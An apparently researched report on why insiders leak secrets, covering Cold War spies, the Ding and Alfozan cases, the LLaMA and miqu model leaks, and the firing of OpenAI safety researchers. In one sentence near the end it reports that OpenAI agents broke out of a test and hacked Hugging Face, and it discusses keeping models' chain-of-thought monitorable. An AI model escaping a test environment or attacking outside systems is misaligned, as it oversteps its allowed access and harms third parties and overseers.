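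The FBI arrested Montes in September 2001, partly to stop her from passing on plans for the war in Afghanistan. At her sentencing she said she had felt "morally obligated to help the island defend itself". She had already agreed to a sentence of 25 years, so she had little to gain by lying about her motive. Cuba had recruited her, but her hostility to American policy made her easier to recruit, so counting her only as a recruit or only as a believer would be misleading.

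Other Americans spied for Communist governments out of conviction after Montes. In Herbig's 2008 report, 14% of the spies who began before 1980 had an allegiance to communism. The share fell to 4% among those who began in the 1980s, then returned to 14% among those who began after 1990. The last figure represents only five people, who spied for Cuba or North Korea. That is too few to show a revival, but it means a few Communist believers were still spying after the Soviet Union collapsed.

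Others went on trying to sell secrets. Brian Regan, the Air Force analyst whom Charney interviewed, began collecting secrets in 1999, when he was running up more than $50,000 in credit card debt. He drafted letters to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi offering satellite intelligence for $13 million and complaining about his pension. His motives were money and resentment, as clearly as those of almost any spy from the 1980s.

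### Which parts of the shift survive

The main motive probably did shift from belief to money after the Second World War, but the evidence comes from comparing the wartime cases with the later database, not from one consistent count. Wartime Soviet intelligence had a supply of committed Communists that its successors lacked. Still, the cases of Kadish and Montes show that some insiders kept spying out of belief in the years when money was the most common motive.

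The decline in money as a motive since the 1980s is also real among the Americans who were caught, but it is partly a return from an unusual peak. Recent spies were only slightly less likely to want money than those who began before 1980, so the decline does not show that offers of money no longer work.

The rise in divided loyalties is better supported. Coders may have been quicker to see divided loyalties in someone born abroad than in someone born in the United States. But the motive also became more common among native-born spies, rising from 16% of those who began in the 1980s to 30% of those who began since 1990, so immigration does not explain all of the rise. Because the database includes only known or suspected offenders, it cannot show how likely people with foreign ties are to spy, and the vast majority of them never do.

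The weakest part of the three-stage account is the claim that state recruitment replaced the older motives. Intelligence services recruited insiders throughout the Cold War, and many of their recruits also wanted money or believed in the cause. Career offers may have become more important for scientists and company engineers, but the evidence comes from individual cases such as You's, and PERSEREC's figures can neither confirm nor refute it.

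## Ambition and national loyalty in the cases at AI companies

PERSEREC's database has so few trade-secret cases that the evidence on why AI researchers might betray secrets comes from a few individual cases. The fullest record, from Linwei Ding's case, shows that he took Google's files to build a business in China and gives little reason to think he acted out of loyalty to the Chinese state. In the newest case, prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, of planting a recording device in a meeting room, but they have not settled on a motive. Alfozan denies the charge and is awaiting trial.

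### Ding's two companies

When Ding joined Google in May 2019, he agreed to keep its confidential information secret and not to do outside work in the same business. He wrote software that helped graphics processors, the chips most widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him authorised access to information about the whole system, including the AI chips Google designs for itself.

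The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sets out what prosecutors said happened next:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding begins uploading confidential files to a personal account |
| From 13 June 2022 | Emails from the head of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, refer to an offer to make him chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and, from about December, meets investors for Rongshu |
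| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| 30 May 2023 | He applies to a start-up incubator as head of his own company, Zhisuan |
| 17 November 2023 | He circulates a presentation citing Chinese national policies on AI |
| 24 November 2023 | He pitches Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| December 2023 | He prepares an application to a Shanghai talent program |
| 14 December 2023 | A Zhisuan memo describes plans to serve state bodies; he books a one-way flight to Beijing |
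| 26 December 2023 | He resigns from Google |

Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), an annual bonus and company stock. The salary, less than $180,000 a year, was below what experienced Google engineers in California usually earned with stock included, so it is unlikely to have been the main attraction. The title and the chance to own part of a young company are more plausible reasons. Within a year he was running a company himself, and he later gave an affiliate of the incubator 7% of it in exchange for capital.

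It isn't clear whether the 2022 offer from Rongshu, a private company, prompted the uploads. The first email in the indictment arrived 23 days after the first upload, but it referred to an offer already made. Prosecutors said the thefts began while the company was recruiting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Press reports disagree about how much Ding took, largely because they count different things. In the first indictment, in March 2024, prosecutors alleged that he took more than 500 files, and in the 2025 indictment, more than 1,000. At a hearing in June 2026, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reported. Only some of these contained the trade secrets in the charges. The government put those at 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google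 Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, and at more than 2,000 pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Google noticed that Ding was copying files only when he uploaded more from China on 2 December 2023. Six days later he told a company investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. Engineers often feel that what they built is partly theirs, so his explanation was not absurd, but he did not mention the earlier files or either of his companies. On 29 November he had also sent colleagues at Zhisuan a document about Google's computing platform that said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

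Ding hid all this from Google, even having another employee scan his badge so he would seem to be in the office, but he was remarkably open in China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree". An intelligence service's agent would normally keep quiet about where his technology came from, but Ding was a founder looking for capital and had to advertise it, because experience with Google's systems was the main thing he could offer investors.

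### Why the order of events decided the ruling

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when Ding uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026).

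The espionage counts also required that Ding, when he committed the theft, intended to benefit a Chinese government body or knew that he would. If an engineer copies files for his start-up and decides six months later to look for government customers, the later decision can't change what he intended when he copied them.

Prosecutors said at trial that Ding intended to help one government-controlled body develop an AI supercomputer and to work with another on custom chips. But their evidence that he wanted to work with such bodies dated from September and October 2023, months after the main uploads had ended.

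To close this gap, Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, argued that a jury could find Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April 2023 from what he did that autumn. Prosecutors also pointed out that Ding had downloaded the stolen files to his own laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking state support, and argued that this was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete by April, and that nobody had asked the jury to treat the download as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

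On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. The order, as quoted in Mint, found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria also wrote that there was no indication "that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government", according to MLex, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

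The prosecutors' inference was plausible. People seldom write down a plan when they first think of it, and anyone hoping to sell AI computing in China might expect public bodies to be among the customers. But governments buy computing almost everywhere. If a likely public customer were enough to establish economic espionage, nearly every theft of AI infrastructure secrets for a foreign start-up would qualify, and the separate crime of trade-secret theft would hardly apply to such cases.

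Ding's lack of organisation may have helped him too. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. This makes sense, because someone with no clear plan for the files in 2022 is less likely to have had a government customer in mind.

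But at the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria described a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Both descriptions can be true if the first refers to how poorly Ding exploited the files and the second to how persistently he copied them.

The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They said he was the main caregiver for his eight-year-old son and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. They added that Zhisuan was defunct and that he might have to leave the United States. Chhabria thought prison was necessary and gave him 12 months minus one day, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit and Mint report a fine of $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison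 for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500.

In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he was appealing his conviction. The sanctions were an executive branch decision and do not reverse Chhabria's finding about what the trial had proved.

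### The same conduct between rival companies

Engineers have taken secrets in similar ways when no foreign state was involved. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, left in January 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought that August. He pleaded guilty in 2020. According to the US Department of Justice, the judge, William Alsup, told him "this is the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen".

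Levandowski did not need the money, since Google had paid him about $120 million for his work on the project. He wanted to run his own company and get self-driving vehicles onto the road faster than he thought Google would. If ambition can lead a man that rich to take a confidential file, it could also be the motive of an engineer who takes files to a start-up in China.

Levandowski received an 18-month prison sentence, longer than Ding's, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. The two cases show that courts can treat a theft that benefits a domestic rival as seriously as one that benefits a Chinese start-up. Sentences for trade-secret theft depend heavily on the court's estimate of the loss, so a longer sentence doesn't necessarily mean the theft was more harmful.

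In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li. It alleged that he had copied confidential files about its Grok model after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI stock. These are a company's claims about an employee leaving for a competitor, and even if accurate, they don't establish his motive. He might have wanted an advantage in his new job or, as Ding said he did, a record of his own work. The complaint did not require xAI to prove his motive, and nobody had reason to look for patriotism because OpenAI is also an American company.

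The recipient's location can change how people interpret the same act. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that at a hearing in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved a different country, though this was a suspicion rather than a finding. The government can reasonably worry more about advanced AI technology reaching China than about it reaching Uber, but that worry is about the consequences of the theft and doesn't help establish why Ding took the files.

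### The accusation against Abdulrahman Alfozan

Prosecutors charged Ding with economic espionage without showing any contact with the Chinese government at the time of the theft. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors describe contacts with people close to the Saudi state but have not charged espionage or theft of trade secrets.

Alfozan, 35, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley. He joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors say that on 28 September 2026 he planted a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed sensitive matters. The FBI arrested him on 9 October according to most reports, or on 8 October according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). OpenAI dismissed him the day he was arrested.

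Alfozan is charged with using or attempting to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that he meant to help a foreign state or anyone else. They have discussed his motive mostly in filings opposing his release on bail, where the issues were whether he would flee and how dangerous he was.

A member of the Saudi royal family, whom prosecutors have not named, allegedly tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project in Saudi Arabia and wrote to him on WhatsApp that the country "needs you more" than the United States did, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Alfozan answered "100", a common way of agreeing. He was also applying to a leadership program at the Misk Foundation, a Saudi non-profit founded by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, according to Metz and Mekelburg's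 *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*.

Investigators also allege that he opened a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs". They say he asked an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with HUMAIN, the state's AI company, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. OpenAI said it had no indication that anyone had improperly accessed its model weights, source code or customer data.

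Each of these facts may have an innocent explanation. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI and has good reason to court a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. He was free to consider such an offer, and agreeing with a flattering message from a prince didn't commit him to anything. An engineer thinking of moving home might also be curious about his employer's dealings there. The searches would be much more incriminating if he made them to find out which meetings to record, but the reported filings don't establish that.

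The evidence about Alfozan's travel is also ambiguous. He, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers said that his wife's permission to stay in the United States ended that day, that he was about to start parental leave and that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November. After the arrest, a Saudi naval officer paid for Alfozan's wife and child to leave sooner. The officer was her brother-in-law, so the payment looks at least partly like help from a relative.

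The Saudi consulate offered to pay Alfozan's bond, whatever the amount. At the hearing on 19 October, the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, said the offer read like "a complete blank check" and kept Alfozan in custody. Alfozan's lawyers had offered about $1 million, which they said was all his wealth, but Tse questioned whether he would be risking anything if the consulate could repay him.

The offer does not show that Alfozan worked for the Saudi government, because the Saudi consulate had previously paid bail for a citizen who had no secrets to offer. He was a student in Oregon accused of killing a teenager with his car. He then fled the country, which gave Tse good reason to worry that Alfozan would flee too.

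Tse later decided that Alfozan was not a flight risk and released him on a $1 million bond, as his lawyer David Rizk confirmed on 24 November. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. According to The National, the trial was expected in January.

Prosecutors have left the motive open. In October they wrote that his conduct was criminal whether he meant "to enrich himself by enhancing his own business prospects", to aid a foreign government, or both. They also warned that more serious charges might follow. If he is guilty, the messages described so far fit someone hoping to bring something valuable to Riyadh at least as well as they fit someone acting on a government's instructions.

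The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes that prosecutors usually prove intent to benefit a foreign state with communications, payments or a documented relationship. The reported communications in Alfozan's case concern a job. Messages asking for OpenAI's information would be much stronger evidence. Prosecutors would also have to show that the royal was acting for the government, because the Saudi royal family has thousands of members and many have private business interests.

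### How unvested equity can hold someone in place

Much of an AI engineer's pay is equity, meaning shares or rights to buy them, which the company hands over gradually. Anyone who resigns or is dismissed usually loses the unvested part, which they have not yet earned. On a common four-year schedule with monthly vesting, someone who joined in July 2025, as Alfozan did, would have earned about 31% of the first grant by October 2026 and would usually lose the rest by leaving then. Alfozan's own terms may have been different.

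Suppose an engineer has $3 million of equity that will vest evenly over the next three years. He would lose all of it if he left now and $2 million if he left in a year. A foreign program that offers a few hundred thousand dollars can't compete on money alone, so it has to offer something he values more, such as control of a laboratory or a senior post in his own country. A rival AI company can recruit him more easily because it can replace the shares he gives up with its own.

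Engineers at successful AI companies are already well paid, which is a reason to expect ambition, rather than need, to explain many betrayals there. Those who steal risk prison and the loss of their remaining equity. But the risk of losing equity deters theft only if the insider expects to be caught, since someone who thinks nobody will notice the copying expects to keep both his shares and the files.

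Unvested equity can also prolong the risk from an employee who has already decided to leave. He may wait months for his next shares to vest, and during that time he still has access to everything his job requires. Ding resigned 19 months after his first upload. The indictment does not give his reason for waiting. He may have stayed for the pay, for continued access or because he wasn't sure Zhisuan would succeed.

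Equity has less hold on employees once they can turn it into cash. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that Google's self-driving project had paid its early staff so much that several no longer needed the job. If xAI's account of Li is right, he had sold about $7 million of stock by the time he copied the files, so losing future shares may have mattered less to him.

### Telling patriotism from ambition

The evidence for patriotism as Ding's motive comes from documents from November and December 2023. His presentation to investors cited a 2017 State Council notice calling for high-performance computing and later rules that encouraged independent innovation in chips and software. The Zhisuan document that proposed copying Google's platform also mentioned adapting it to "China's national conditions". He may have believed all of this, but he was writing for investors and colleagues, who had reason to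 care whether government policy would create demand. An American founder might cite a Pentagon strategy to investors for the same reason.

In his 2025 ruling, Chhabria contrasted an intent to benefit China with Ding "benefiting himself through an opportunity PRC was providing", as quoted by PYMNTS. The state can make an ambition easier to achieve without being the reason for it. Ding also had a commercial reason to choose China. Silicon Valley has many engineers who know how Google builds its data centres, and several companies there can build their own. That knowledge was much scarcer in China, so investors there were likely to value it more.

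Language, family and contacts may also have made China an easier place for Ding to start a company, whatever he felt about its government. He had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021, a year before the first upload. Neither his US residency nor his Chinese citizenship proves loyalty to that country.

Patriotism is easier to recognise when the insider sacrifices something for it. Ben-Ami Kadish took no payment from Israel while he was helping it. A. Q. Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister before anyone had offered him a laboratory. The evidence about Ding shows no comparable sacrifice. He wanted a senior post and then ownership of a company. He may have given up income to get them, but founders of ordinary start-ups do the same.

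The best argument for taking nationalism seriously as a motive is that recruiters appeal to it. The Saudi royal allegedly wrote to Alfozan that Saudi Arabia needed him. Herbig found divided loyalties in 45% of the Americans who began spying since 1990. A recruiter can also appeal to national feeling and ambition together, since leading an AI project at home brings status among relatives and former classmates as well as power over the work. But Herbig's figure comes mostly from people who passed government secrets, and the royal's alleged message is better evidence of what he thought would persuade Alfozan than of what Alfozan wanted.

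When a job serves both a person's country and his career, his acceptance can't show which mattered more. A choice between country and career would be more informative, such as whether to accept a better offer from a third country, or whether to pass on the secret when his own country offered him nothing. Ding's record contains no such choice, and the published allegations against Alfozan don't describe one.

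## Belief in open-source AI as a reason to leak

Many people sincerely believe that the public ought to have advanced AI models, and an insider who shares this belief might leak an employer's model without wanting anything in return. An engineer who takes secrets to a foreign start-up can hope for a senior post there, whereas a leaker who puts a model online for everyone has nothing left to sell. No insider is publicly known to have leaked a model because of this belief. The leakers' motives remain unknown even in the two best-known unauthorised releases, of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

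### The argument for publishing weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, inspect and modify the model and run it on their own hardware. People often call such models open source, but "open-weight" is more accurate, because many developers release the weights without the training data.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, is a prominent defender of openness. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks that leaving a few companies in control of it creates another danger, because they then decide who may work at the frontier and what everyone else can see. He compares AI to railways, electricity and the internet, which changed who held power as well as what people could make. He considers many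 of the companies' leaders thoughtful, but doesn't think good intentions can replace governance.

Konwinski also argues that secrecy makes AI less safe. "Safety is error correction," he writes, and he says medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Finally, he appeals to scientific custom, arguing that universities produced many of the ideas behind modern AI, yet their researchers can barely get access to the systems that companies built on them.

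Companies made similar points in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. They added that open weights free customers from depending on a single supplier and give cyber defenders models as capable as the attackers' own. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison counted 235 signatories to the letter. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), they included OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models.

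The number of signatures is weak evidence of how many people hold the belief, because many signatories have a commercial interest in openness. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, suggests that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. He still thinks there are important arguments for open models, including that they reduce the concentration of power. An employee could find those arguments persuasive whatever Nvidia's reasons for making them.

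### From publishing to leaking

These arguments are about what developers and governments should do. An insider who wanted to use them to justify a leak would have to believe three things:

1. The world would be better off if everyone had this model.
2. The employer is withholding it and won't release it soon enough.
3. An employee may override that decision, despite having promised to keep the model secret.

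Public defenders of open weights generally stop well before the third. Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons with its own computing power, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies. The companies' letter calls for legal remedies against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. The tradition of open-source software doesn't support a leak either, since its pioneers mostly gave away code they had written themselves.

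Konwinski's objection to concentrated power also counts against the leaker. He criticises Anthropic for a policy, since reversed, that could worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems, without telling them. The real problem, he writes, was that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make." An employee who publishes a model also decides for everyone, and is less accountable than the company. A believer could answer that leakers don't keep the power they take, because afterwards everybody has the model. Theodore Hall, by contrast, wanted to end a monopoly but gave the bomb's design to one government. The believer's answer is a fair reply to the worry about monopoly, but it doesn't explain why one employee should decide.

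Different arguments for openness would also lead to different disclosures. Someone who mainly wanted outside scrutiny could show a model to a few independent researchers, and someone who cared about scientific custom would want to publish the methods and data too. Only someone who wanted to spread power would clearly need to release the weights for anyone to download.

### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, for non-commercial use to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, about a week after it began taking requests, someone posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a big technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval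 process", and it sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files. It refused to answer questions about the leak's origin, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*.

The best clue to the leaker's identity came from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who downloaded the files and found among them a working link to Meta's servers. He took it to be the personal link Meta had sent to the leaker. In an interview transcript that he posted as shawwn, he guessed that the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could trace the link. His guess is reasonable, but the link shows at most whose access the leaker used. The applicant might have shared it with a friend, or someone might have stolen it. The leaker has never publicly explained the leak, and the motive could have been belief in openness, mischief or a wish to impress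 4chan.

Presser left a much fuller record of his motives, but he only helped spread weights that were already public. In the notes to his download script, *llama-dl*, he wrote that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He was also impatient, because the 4chan download was going to take more than 16 hours. When Meta shut off the faster link at about two in the morning, he left a party to copy the files to another host because "the idea of pulling this off was too enticing". He assumed thousands of people had then downloaded LLaMA, and found this "very gratifying". His belief seems genuine, but he plainly also enjoyed the challenge and the attention.

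His belief in open models also had a limit. He noted that critics ask whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements. He answered, "No, but we're not there yet," and added that this might change within ten years. Someone who reasons this way might spread one model but refuse to spread a more dangerous one.

On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the Mistral model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name miqu-1-70b. Someone posted a link on 4chan the same day. In most early tests, the model matched or beat the best one Mistral had published, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

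Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the leak on "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. He said that the model was an old one, retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and that the leaked copy was watermarked. The copy was also quantised, or compressed by storing the weights less precisely. Instead of demanding its removal, he apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution".

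Mensch's statement is the main evidence about who leaked the model. Mistral may have identified the customer's copy from its watermark, but Mensch didn't explain how he knew, name the leaker, or give a motive. "Over-enthusiastic" could describe a believer in open models, or someone excited to have a good one before everybody else. Mensch also had reason to play down the leak, since his company relied on the goodwill of open-source developers and had customers to reassure.

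If Presser and Mensch are right, neither leaker worked for the company that made the model. Both would still count as insiders because they had authorised access, but their cases are weak evidence about whether an AI company's own researchers would leak its most valuable models.

No later leak with a documented open-source motive is publicly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so it evidently doesn't count LLaMA or miqu as theft. Nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents became public in March 2026, but because of a misconfigured publishing system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). OpenAI later fired three employees for allegedly sharing information with an outside AI safety group, as Washenko reported in *OpenAI fires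 three employees who allegedly shared info* (2026), but concern about safety is a different motive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a security agenda, lists ideology, financial pressure and foreign recruitment as things that could compromise an insider, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that ideology has already compromised one.

### What believers can do instead

Someone who thinks models should be public can work for a developer that publishes them. Mistral says it was founded to put "frontier AI in everyone's hands". It began in April 2023, the month after the LLaMA leak, and two of its three founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on LLaMA at Meta. Starting a company gave them a way to spread powerful models without leaking their employer's work, and a chance to make money. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*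 notes that CEO Arthur Mensch's argument for open models also promotes Mistral's products.

The Allen Institute for AI releases more than most developers. As Willison explains, it publishes the training data, training process and intermediate versions of its Olmo models as well as the weights. People who believe in open models can also campaign for them. Nathan Lambert, who worked on open models at the institute, prepared testimony for Congress on the subject in September 2026, and in October his newsletter, Interconnects, introduced Trillium Labs, which aims to foster open research on frontier AI.

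These alternatives probably draw many committed believers away from the companies with the most to leak. They don't suit everyone because, as Konwinski says, closed companies have the largest computers and much of the talent. A researcher may join one despite disagreeing with its secrecy, or come to disagree only after joining.

A leak would also achieve less than the leaker might hope. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that open models are widely seen as three to six months behind the best closed ones, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also puts the delay at a few months. An insider would therefore risk prison to release something the public could probably soon download legally. Turing Post reports that Lambert doubts open models will ever catch up, but even if he is right, a leak would close the gap only until the company trained its next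 model.

An unauthorised release also brings fewer of the benefits that believers want. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* quoted Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, who said that after the leak LLaMA was "still relatively closed to the public at large", but available to every malicious actor who looked for it. A university or company that respects the law can't safely build on stolen weights. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face and a leading supporter of open AI, warned users not to upload them. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research. That July, only a few months after the leak, Meta made the more capable Llama 2 legally available for general download.

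Presser was excited partly because ordinary people could use LLaMA. One user reported running the largest version on a single rented chip for about $1.50 an hour. The biggest models now need far more hardware, so companies and governments would be better placed than hobbyists to use a leaked copy. Someone who wants to spread power widely therefore has a strong reason to hesitate before leaking one.

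### Why a single leak could be enough

Few believers may ever leak anything, but nobody could undo even one leak. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses LLaMA to illustrate how hard it is to control a model after sharing it, even with selected researchers. In their letter in favour of open weights, the companies also concede that a developer can't control them after release. Klaus Fuchs could pass on less as his belief weakened, but someone who posts a model online can't take it back if they change their mind, and colleagues may have no time to notice anything wrong.

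A leaker doesn't need a buyer, a handler or any contact with a foreign state, so the usual warning signs may be missing. Strong opinions about openness are too common in AI research to be a useful warning sign. The copying might be noticed, but the files aren't necessarily very large. The four LLaMA models totaled about 235 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external drive.

Technical methods take up much less space, and a believer in open science might want to publish those too. People familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details behind many of its projects, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it invests heavily in protection against insiders.

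Leaking to the public may also be easier than leaking to a foreign government because the leaker can think of it as a public service. Presser's followers gave him attention, and Mensch answered the miqu leak with a joke. Neither leaker is publicly known to have been prosecuted. An employee who leaked a leading company's newest model today should expect much harsher treatment, but might still expect gratitude from strangers online.

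Believers in open-source AI could have more reason to leak in the future. Willison reads the companies' letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open-weight models. If the US imposed such restrictions, believers would lose some of their lawful ways to act on their belief, and they might no longer get an open equivalent by waiting a few months. A company that promised openness and then stopped publishing its models could also raise the risk of leaks, because employees who had joined for the openness would now have a grievance against the company too.

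## Beliefs about safety and about who should hold advanced AI

An insider who leaks a model out of belief in openness wants more people to have it. Researchers who worry about safety often want companies to build powerful AI more slowly and let outsiders check their work, which is close to the opposite. This worry has led some to resign, sign public letters and work closely with outside safety groups. In the best-known cases, nobody has publicly accused them of giving technology to a rival company or a foreign state. Theodore Hall, by contrast, gave atomic secrets to a foreign state because of a belief about who should hold the bomb.

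### Four ways to act on a safety belief

Warning the public or a regulator is the best documented response. Anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024, and the signers of several open letters have warned the public. A warning need not reveal secrets, since an employee can say a company is moving too fast without describing how its models work.

Sharing research with outside safety groups is also well documented, partly because AI companies arrange much of it themselves. It becomes a breach when an insider shares something the company hasn't cleared. Employees and managers can disagree in good faith about what has been cleared.

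An insider could also obstruct the employer's work by delaying a project, holding back results or spoiling a training run. None of the disputes described below involves an accusation of obstruction. It is hard to recognise because a researcher who is deliberately slow looks much like one who is stuck. Some writers have claimed that Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in Germany's wartime nuclear research, held back work on a bomb for moral reasons. Most historians doubt this, but the project's failure alone can't show whether he did.

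Hall gave technology to another state. In the AI cases, prosecutors have not attributed a safety motive to Linwei Ding or to Abdulrahman Alfozan, who denies the charge against him.

A safety warning can also contain technical information. On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. This alerted readers worried about safety to a possible danger, but also gave OpenAI's competitors a possible way to improve their own models. Whoever supplied the details may have cared about only one of these effects.

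### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI began investigating that leak and soon afterwards dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The news broke on 1 October. OpenAI has not accused them of spying, and they deny being the article's source.

All three had argued for keeping AI systems' reasoning visible. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and people can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to preserve people's ability to do this, and Wang was a co-author. The fullest account of what followed is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by the Hindustan Times.

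In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit safety group, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sending it to Greenblatt.

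Korbak's outside contacts came from a different project. In July OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI let METR investigate. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

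In September OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with him to disappear. A week later the company called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

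The three reported hearing different reasons. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company cited her having accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive.

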